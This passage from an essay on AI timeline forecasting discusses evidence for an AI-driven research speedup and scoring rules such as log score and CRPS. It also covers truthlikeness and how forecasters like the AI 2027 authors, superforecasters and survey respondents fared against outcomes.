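Christiano, who had argued in 2018 for a slow takeoff lasting years, now thought a very fast one was possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three if companies kept to their current path without slowing down. He meant AI so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

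One in three is a high probability for such an event, but Christiano still thought it more likely not to happen. If it does happen, it will count against his older view, because his test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years first, and there would have been no time for that.

Patel also came to expect superintelligence much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away, but he now expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

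Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were moving them too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He pointed out that when growth compounds, small differences in how fast it accelerates can change the date dramatically. He also thought many of the revisions were overdue, because the companies had been reporting faster internal progress for months, and people who took them seriously had less reason to be surprised by METR.

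The cautious reading fits the public evidence better than the group's near-consensus on 2027. Under this reading, the speedup is still a serious matter even if the central estimate is wrong.

### Could experiment compute explain it?

Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them. One of his main objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. He used a model of Greenblatt's to estimate that raising experiment compute to twice its trend level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no additional help from AI.

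In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic almost certainly increased its R&D compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, each can make use of more experiments, so a sensible company would give them more chips. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra compute is included.

The model behind this makes the rate of software progress proportional to

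labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives 44%, so AI's direct share could plausibly fall below half.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, though, and the company has not published the amount. Anthropic also needs chips to serve customers and train models, so it may not have been able to give its researchers as many as they could use. And if it bought more chips because AI had made researchers more productive, AI still helped cause the resulting progress.

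The objection matters more for what happens next. An AI company can use better research software almost immediately, but getting more chips takes money and time. If much of the speedup depends on more chips, the feedback loop will compound more slowly than one that runs on software alone.

### What would researchers give up?

Tadepalli also doubts that AI could have made researchers as productive as these calculations require. His explainer used a labour uplift of 7, which made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later calculated that, in the same model, this uplift is equivalent to having nearly eleven times the experiment compute. The model therefore implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli suspects that the researchers would disagree.

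OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up about 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

This is a better question than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them weigh AI against something else of value. But it concerns a different company, and it measures the gain over GPT-5.2, not over having no AI. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be a little higher than 1.3. Putting an uplift of 1.3 into the August formula, with Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, gives an Automated Coder around May 2029, about two years later than the April 2027 date produced by an uplift of 10.

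Google DeepMind's recovery gives him another reason for doubt. Six months earlier, its best public model had been far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and he had assumed that those two companies' better internal models would keep them ahead. By November, DeepMind's new Gemini models were competitive again. If AI help were now decisive, the company with the best internal AI should be extending its lead. This is fair evidence against a runaway lead but not strong evidence against a speedup, since a company that starts behind can copy ideas and may be getting much help from its own AI.

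### Research, revenue and ordinary work

Even if METR is right about research, AI may not soon be better than experts at everything else. Tadepalli objects that the assessment doesn't address the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and this objection is hard to answer with the present evidence. It doesn't affect the forecast for AI research in 2027, but the 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI depends on that step being short.

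Tests of ordinary work give some reason for doubt. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. High scores on well-specified tasks did not yet mean reliable performance on office work.

Revenue is another possible check. If AI is improving twice as fast, customers should be getting more valuable products sooner. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was instead slowing. Growth had been speeding up earlier in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

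That increase was not evidence that growth was accelerating at either leading company. OpenAI had been growing by a factor of 3 or 4 a year and Anthropic by a factor of 10, so the combined rate moved towards 10 as Anthropic's share of the total grew, without any change in either company's rate. Growth was still very fast in the summer. The rise from about $60 billion in the spring to $100 billion by July is an annual factor of between 5 and 8, depending on whether the first figure dates from March or April. Another tenfold year would take $100 billion to a trillion, so some slowing was always likely.

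Revenue also comes from the models a company sells, while much of METR's evidence for a lasting speedup came from models that Anthropic had not released. Slower revenue growth is therefore weak evidence against faster research. It would be stronger evidence against the forecasts if it continued for a year or so after the improved models went on sale, because that would suggest the gains did not extend to the work customers pay for.

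### From a speedup to a takeoff

The evidence now favours the view that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is the first step in the feedback loop. How large the speedup is and how it will change are much less certain. Research could level off at twice its old pace, but a takeoff requires each improved AI to make the next improvement come sooner still. METR has compared only one faster period with one slower one, which is not enough to show whether this is happening.

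This settles little, because two estimates of AI's contribution in 2026 fit very different forecasts for 2027. Lifland and colleagues also tried filtering their simulations on both a speedup of 1.2 for May and the 1.7 for November. By those estimates, the part of the speedup above 1 would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it keeps gaining 0.5 every six months, progress in November 2027 will be 2.7 times as fast as the historical rate. If it keeps multiplying by 3.5, progress will be 9.6 times as fast. The year from November 2026 would contain about 2.2 years' worth of progress at the historical rate in the first case and about 4.1 in the second.

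Neither result shows how long a takeoff would last, because nobody knows how many years of progress at the old rate separate AI that matches human experts from AI far beyond them. On the second path, a gap of four such years would close in about twelve months, but a gap of twenty would take longer unless the acceleration continued.

More measurements from inside the companies would reduce this uncertainty, but the tests used to make them are becoming less informative. Anthropic's models already scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks behind AECI. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure in METR's tests of public models.

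## How should a forecast with the right direction and the wrong date be scored?

Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2029 and a one-year takeoff follows. *AI 2027* would then have been right about the direction and mechanism of progress, but about two years too early. Whether that makes it a good forecast depends on what other people were predicting in 2025 and on how much credit a near miss deserves. Statisticians have good tools for comparing forecasters, but they disagree about how to score near misses, as do philosophers who study how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

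### How much credit does direction earn?

An outcome can favour one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = probability A gave to the outcome / probability B gave to the outcome

Someone who starts with even odds on which of the two understands AI better, and sees an outcome with a ratio of 2 in A's favour, should move to odds of 2 to 1 on A, or a probability of 67%. People often state the ratio in bits, using its base-2 logarithm. A ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and a ratio of 1 is zero bits, or no evidence.

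Predicting the right direction gains a forecaster little credit except over people who expected a plateau. Suppose that in April 2025 a believer in fast takeoff gave a 99% chance that AI would be clearly more capable by the end of 2026, and a sceptic gave 95%. AI did improve, but the believer's probability was only 1.04 times the sceptic's, which is an advantage of 0.06 bits. The believer would need about seventeen independent successes like this to gain one bit. Against someone who expected a plateau and gave only 20%, the same outcome is worth 2.3 bits.

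Many critics of *AI 2027* did not expect a plateau. In the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027*, one reader doubted that even a hardcore sceptic's predictions for mid-2025 would have been much less accurate than the scenario's. Another, who accepted the label of sceptic, said his technical expectations differed significantly from the scenario's only from the start of 2027, when its AI nearly closes the research loop. If most critics thought like this, the events of 2025 could not have shown which side was right, however accurate the scenario had been.

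A predicted rate of progress is more informative than a predicted direction. Superforecasters and AI experts both expected AI to improve, so Todd could rank them only because they had also predicted by how much.

### The olympiad forecasts

The test Yudkowsky and Christiano found in 2021 was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this yearly contest, school students attempt six very hard problems, and about 8% of them win gold.

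In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal, under the human time limits, at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no probability. Christiano defined the hardest problem by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

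The terms had a gap because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which could include an attempt made months after the contest. Christiano wrote on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would have gone up to about 10% for a version like that. He also ruled out partial credit and said a company could not make a hundred attempts and report whichever one won gold.

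The gap did not matter, because two companies announced gold-level results within days of the July 2025 contest. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its model, and they gave it the same score. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and he confirmed the result.

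Neither model solved the sixth problem. Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), therefore thought the result was not very clear-cut, since Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. That is a fair defence of Christiano's reasoning, but he also gave a probability for the medal itself, the only question on which both he and Yudkowsky gave one.

Yudkowsky gave AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the ratio is 2 and Yudkowsky gains one bit. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92/84 and Christiano would have gained only 0.13 bits. Before the result, Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a win. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits from the gold, but he would have lost 0.39 bits if AI had failed.

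The bet provided only one bit of evidence, which is not much. Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, he should get twice as much weight as Christiano as an expert. A reader replied that 1.05 times was more accurate, and Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as advice. Christiano and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for a few hours at most, so the bet compared two quick guesses more than two theories of AI. Christiano also thought it was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proof.

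Christiano also said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard" (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. In odds, the first change is from 1:3 to 2:3, which is exactly one bit, and the second is about 1.2 bits. His takeoff estimate might rise because a win would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit AI more than slow, smooth scaling does. The actual win fits that reasoning badly, because OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose language model with very little work aimed at the olympiad. The gold is reasonable evidence that powerful AI will come sooner, but weaker evidence for a sudden takeoff than Christiano had expected.

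### Two ways to score a date

The olympiad question had two possible answers, but a forecaster who predicts a date spreads probability over many years. A scoring rule turns that spread and the actual date into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe.

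Some natural-looking rules fail this test because they reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so a 70% forecast scores 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for saying so, but 0.7 for claiming to be certain it will happen.

The logarithmic score avoids this by taking the logarithm of that probability:

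log score = log₂(probability given to the year in which the event happens)

A log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the likelihood ratio in bits, so the olympiad calculation already compared log scores.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole forecast. Let F(t) be the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by date t, and let T be the date when it happens. Then

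CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

The term 1{t ≥ T} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The formula squares the gap between the forecast probability and this value at every date, then adds up the results. For a single yes-or-no question, the squared gap is called the Brier score. For dates, CRPS is measured in years, and if a forecaster was certain of one date, her CRPS is the number of years by which she missed. A lower CRPS is better here, but this is only a convention. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

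Consider two forecasters who both gave 10% to 2029, the year in which the event happens. The near forecaster put 80% on 2028 and 10% on 2030. The far forecaster put 10% on 2030 and 80% on 2038. Their base-2 log scores are both −3.32. The CRPS here is the sum of the squared errors in each forecaster's cumulative probability at the end of each year. The near forecaster gave the event an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and it had not happened, which adds 0.8² = 0.64. She gave it a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2029, and it had happened, which adds 0.1² = 0.01. Her total is 0.65 years, and the far forecaster's is 5.93 years.

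The choice of scoring rule determines whether a forecast that is one year out scores better than one that is nine years out. Gneiting and Raftery mention an argument that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, and note that atmospheric scientists have argued otherwise. For most purposes, the atmospheric scientists' view suits AI forecasts better, because a government that had prepared for 2028 would be much readier in 2029 than one that had prepared for 2038.

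*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns, however, that the CRPS can be quite lenient towards extreme errors. If someone was certain of 2027 and the event comes in 2028, her CRPS penalty is only one year. Under the logarithmic score her penalty is infinite, because she gave 2028 zero probability.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) disputes even the usual claim that the CRPS rewards probability placed near the outcome. The score rewards forecasts whose median is near the outcome, and such forecasts can put little probability there. Suppose the event comes in 2032. One forecaster put 50% on 2027, 50% on 2037 and nothing on the years between. Another put 40% on 2032 and 60% on 2042. The first scores 2.5 years and the second 3.6. Lower is better, so the forecaster who ruled out the correct year gets the better score.

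Du also objects that the CRPS can rank forecasters differently depending on the scale used to measure the same quantity. Suppose that in January 2025 one person predicts an event for January 2026 and another predicts it for January 2033, and it happens in January 2029. The early forecaster missed by three years and the late one by four. But the wait was four times as long as the early forecaster predicted and half as long as the late one predicted, so the late forecaster wins if errors are measured as ratios. Under the logarithmic score, the difference between two forecasters' scores is the same on any scale.

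### Verdicts given before the event

Now take two forecasters who both expect the event eventually but disagree about when.

| The event happens | A's probability | B's probability | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 50% | 5% | A ahead by 3.32 bits |
| In 2028–2030 | 30% | 10% | A ahead by 1.58 bits |
| Later | 20% | 85% | B ahead by 2.09 bits |

If nothing has happened by the end of 2027, B leads by 0.93 bits, because B gave that outcome a 95% chance and A gave it 50%, a ratio of 1.9. Newspapers would probably report that A had been wrong. But if the event then comes in 2029, A gains 2.51 bits on B, because once the period through 2027 is ruled out, A's remaining probability puts 60% on 2028–2030 and B's puts about 10.5% there. A therefore finishes 1.58 bits ahead.

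B's lead at the end of 2027 is evidence in its favor, and an observer who began with even odds should then put about 66% on B. That lead isn't final, because A was never more than half sure of 2027 and most of the evidence was still to come. If the event had still not happened by the end of 2030, the observer should put only 19% on A.

At the end of 2026 there is even less to score. A forecaster who had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then would be only 0.15 bits behind one who had given it no chance. When headlines in January 2026 reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and delayed his timeline, no date had yet passed that could count heavily against his original forecast.

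Declaring victory early has the same problem. The speed-up at Anthropic was in the direction that believers in fast takeoff had predicted, but even Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance to one that large by November. He would gain at most two bits against a rival who had given it 1%, and lose at least one bit against a rival who had given it 8%.

Each version of a forecast should be scored separately. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and by August 2026 it was November 2027. If that milestone arrives in late 2027, the August forecast should be scored as accurate and the December one as about two years too late.

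### Scoring a scenario

*AI 2027* is a story that gives dates but no probabilities. One way to grade it is to check whether the most likely outcome happened, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score. This is a poor way to grade a date. Two forecasters who both considered 2027 the most likely year would get the same score, even if one gave it a 20% chance and the other 95%. An arrival in January 2028 would also count as no better than one in 2050.

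A grader could instead invent a spread of probabilities around the story's date, but the choice of spread can decide the result. If the event comes in 2029, a narrow spread that gives that year 2% scores 2.3 bits worse than a wide one that gives it 10%. The grader's choice alone would create that gap, which is more than twice what the olympiad bet was worth.

It is better to use the odds that the forecasters gave elsewhere, if they gave any. The forecaster in the earlier example gives 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028 and 13% to 2029, and we can assume she gives 5% to each of the ten years after that. The table shows her CRPS, in years, for each way the grader might read her forecast.

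| The event comes in | Only her most likely year, 2027 | Only her median, 2029 | Her whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2029 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2035 | 8 | 6 | 2.6 |

A scenario set in 2027, the year a forecaster considers most likely, looks excellent if the event comes that year and terrible if it comes in 2035. The probabilities she actually assigns to different years do moderately well in both cases.

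The score for *AI 2027* depends heavily on which forecast is used. If a superhuman coder arrives in mid-2028, the scenario will have been about fifteen months too early, but Lifland's median will have been two years too late. A member of the AI 2027 team wrote under *Checking in on AI-2027* that the story was close to most of the team's most likely years, which were mostly 2027 or 2028. Scott Alexander called it an "80th percentile fast scenario". If that is right, the team gave an 80% chance to events moving more slowly than the story. If events do move more slowly, then on a logarithmic score the team will be only a quarter of a bit behind a forecaster who gave that outcome 95%, and well ahead of anyone who thought it unlikely.

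A story made from the most likely next step at each point will usually run too fast, even if every step is well judged, because long delays add more time than lucky breaks save. Suppose AI must pass three obstacles, and each independently has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of 12 and a 20% chance of 30. A writer who picks the most likely duration each time gets 18 months, but the chance that all three obstacles take 6 months is only one in eight. The most likely total is 24 months, and the median is 36.

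Readers made this point in the same discussion. The author answered that the team had not followed the recipe strictly, because always choosing the most likely option produces a story with none of the surprises of real life. They had chosen likely steps but also considered whether the whole story was plausible. This probably reduced the bias without removing it, so some delay relative to the story was predictable from how the team wrote it.

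It is still fair to grade the story itself, because the story persuaded people and most of them never saw the medians. Grading the 2027 date shows how well the public was informed, while grading the forecasters' probabilities shows how far to trust them next time. But graders have to choose between the two before the outcome is known. Otherwise, the authors can point to the title if the event comes in 2027 and to their medians if it comes later, and their critics can do the reverse.

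A scenario should also be compared with a competing forecast. One participant in the discussion knew of nobody else who had predicted the same test scores at about the same time, and thought it would help if somebody wrote a much slower scenario running through 2028. Without one, graders can measure how far *AI 2027* missed, but not whether a sceptic who made equally specific predictions would have missed by more.

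### When is one false theory nearer the truth than another?

The solar system has eight planets. Someone who says nine is wrong, but less wrong than someone who says nine billion. Philosophers call a claim's closeness to the truth its truthlikeness, which has proved surprisingly hard to define.

Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define closeness to the truth in the early 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that he divided a theory's consequences into true and false ones. A theory gets closer to the truth if it gains true consequences without gaining false ones, or loses false ones without losing true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other.

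Suppose a forecast wrongly says that AI will take over coding in 2027. Adding a true prediction about revenue also adds a new falsehood, that AI will take over coding in 2027 and revenue will rise as predicted. Removing errors doesn't help either. Suppose the forecast also wrongly said that superintelligence would arrive by 2028, and the forecaster deletes that claim. The original forecast implied that "if AI takes over coding in 2027, superintelligence will arrive by 2028". Logicians count such a statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, so deleting the error also removes a true statement that the forecast implied.

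If we counted only a forecast's true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, adding details to a failed scenario could raise its score, however implausible the details were. By that measure, the claim that there are nine planets, all made of green cheese, is closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine planets.

Tichý and Graham Oddie instead compared the world a theory describes with the actual one. In a simple version, a judge lists the basic features of the world and counts how many the theory gets wrong. If the theory leaves several possibilities open, the judge averages the counts across them. This method fits the common feeling that a forecast can be right about nearly everything except the date.

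Oddie has also argued that closeness of this kind conflicts with the scoring of probabilities, a conflict Mărginean (2026) describes in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*. Adding a possibility further from the truth seems like it should never bring a forecast closer to the truth, yet rules that reward honest probabilities break this principle. Suppose an event comes in 2032. Someone who was certain of 2028 gets a CRPS of 4 years, while someone who split her probability evenly between 2028 and 2037 gets a better score of 2.25, although 2037 is further from the truth than 2028. Mărginean would rather give up the principle than the scoring rules. That seems right for forecasts, because the split honestly reported a doubt that events justified.

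The main difficulty with counting features is that the result depends on how the judge describes them. Suppose the takeoff comes after 2027, lasts less than a year, and is driven by AI doing AI research. The table compares this scenario with two forecasts.

| Question | What happens | Early, fast forecast | Sceptical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it come by the end of 2027? | No | Yes | No |
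| Does it last less than a year? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does AI research by AI drive it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do date and speed match (early and fast, or late and slow)? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do date and mechanism match (early with AI research by AI, or late without it)? | No | Yes | Yes |

The early forecast gets one of the three questions about date, length and mechanism wrong, and the sceptical forecast gets two wrong. If a judge keeps the question about date but replaces the other two with the questions about matching, the early forecast gets all three wrong and the sceptical one still gets two wrong. The sceptical forecast now wins, even though anyone who knows the answers to one set of questions can work out the answers to the other.

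The matching question about date and speed is a real one, since forecasters do argue about whether a late takeoff would also be a slow one. The matching question about mechanism is certainly contrived. Logic alone doesn't favour the plain questions over the matching ones, but the plain questions are more practical because an observer can check each of them separately.

Even when the answers are numbers, it can be hard to judge which wrong guess is closer. Mărginean asks whether guesses of $16 and $4 are equally far off when the answer is $8, since both are wrong by a factor of two, and concludes that no single formula fits every case. In one of his examples, the question is which year Romania's national day commemorates, and the answer is 1918. A guess of 1929 is much closer in time than 1859, but 1859 is arguably the better answer, because Wallachia and Moldavia united that year and Romanians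 could have chosen that event for their national day. By the same reasoning, if AI systems doing AI research lead to a takeoff in 2029, a forecast of 2033 that described this process could be nearer the truth than a forecast of 2028 that expected takeoff to come from scanning a human brain.

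## Did forecasters who expected slower progress do better?

Forecasters who expected slower progress mostly did not do better. On test scores, mathematics and revenue, they usually underestimated progress by more than *AI 2027* overestimated it. They did better on jobs and economic growth, where AI had not had a large effect by October 2026.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants, split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts, forecast the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four months of forecasting and discussion in four stages. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good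 short-term forecasters held particular views about the distant future.

The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers, and published the results in a paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and a summary. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results AI later achieved. The last column converts these probabilities into bits, the measure of evidence used for the olympiad bet.

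| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

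Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did much worse. The experts' total lead would be six bits, or odds of about 65 to 1, if the four results were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would have missed them all.

The experts gave the olympiad gold about the same probability as Christiano, who doubted it more than Yudkowsky did in their bet. Christiano's upper limit of 8% was still more than three times the superforecasters' estimate, though the two questions had slightly different terms.

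Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This may be partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters on the questions about green technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have helped the AI experts and hurt the climate experts.

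Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor record on AI is a reason to distrust their short-term AI forecasts, but it doesn't show that people who worry more about AI forecast better.

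A later question, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will test the two groups on something closer to takeoff. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The experts will gain 3.2 bits over the superforecasters if he does, while the superforecasters will gain only 0.12 bits over the experts if he doesn't.

### The 2025 survey

The 421 people who took the AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025 seemed especially likely to expect too much of AI. Most came from the Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

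The table compares their median forecasts with the year-end results. A figure above 100% in the last column means AI improved more than they expected.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
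| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |

The starting scores for the first three tests include results from OpenAI's o3 model. Some respondents answered before the survey added o3's scores, when the starting score for SWE-bench Verified was 55%. Measured from 55%, the actual gain was 78% of the forecast gain.

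SWE-bench Verified was the only one of these tests on which the median respondent overestimated progress, and it was also the worst result for *AI 2027*. A reader would conclude from that test alone that enthusiasts exaggerate, but from Cybench alone that even enthusiasts are too cautious.

Epoch AI found two likely reasons why the Cybench forecast missed. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

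The revenue miss is harder to excuse. The starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. At a steady growth rate, it would have passed the $16 billion forecast after about seven months instead of twelve.

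Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can have long timelines without expecting low test scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that human-level AI is several decades away. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it, which no result on FrontierMath could settle.

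### Too slow and too fast at once

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI, while the AI Futures Project had found that progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Both conclusions can be right because *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than nearly every other forecast.

Todd started with his own predictions. In March 2025 he published an article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, with rough figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. That August he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and made formal forecasts alongside experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He compared his answers with theirs and with the outcomes, then added other surveys and public statements.

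These questions were not representative of AI as a whole, because several concerned mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and AI has advanced especially fast. But Todd did not choose them to make himself look good. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three were within the range he had given and two were far too slow.

The pace multiplier used to grade *AI 2027* also works for forecasts of slow progress. A multiplier above 1 means progress was faster than forecast. The table counts the panel's forecasts from August 2025.

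| Forecaster | Level | Expected | Reached | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | By October 2026 | At least 15 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | By the end of 2025 | At least 4 |
| Most of the panel | Three-hour time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | April 2026 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | By July 2026 | At least 1.4 |
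| *AI 2027* | Average of many measures | | | 0.65, later 0.75 |

According to the later grade, *AI 2027* described progress about a third faster than it actually was. Most of the panel expected time horizons to grow at half their actual speed.

The comparison somewhat favours *AI 2027*, because its figure averages good and bad predictions, which partly cancel out, while each of the other figures comes from a single question. Some of the scenario's predictions did much worse than its average. But Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

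Mathematics produced the largest misses. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median answer had been 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a bolder forecast, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted it, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

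Todd gives two reasons for his own slow forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress did stay fast. He had also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise when it grows exponentially, with the rise from 10% to 20% taking about as long as the rise from 2% to 4%.

The leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much. According to Todd, someone who allowed six to eighteen months for whatever these leaders said would happen in six would have done pretty well. He calls their forecasts only slightly too optimistic, which is reasonable if the error is measured in months. But if something predicted to take six months takes eighteen, progress is at 0.33 times the predicted pace, much worse than *AI 2027*'s average.

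The same people look worse on other scorecards. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, covers what it considers the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the olympiad gold had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Less famous people also expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, would reach 75% by the end of the year. It reached 37.2%.

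These lists don't contradict Todd. Widely publicized predictions tend to be extreme, so a collection of them will contain many that were too fast. Asking everyone the same question in a survey gives a better idea of what people expected. By spring 2026, forecasters who had expected slower progress were adjusting their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that both groups on the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

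### Biological anchors

The most influential slow forecast of the early 2020s was Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors," which put AGI around the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and how fast the available computation was growing, then worked out when there would be enough.

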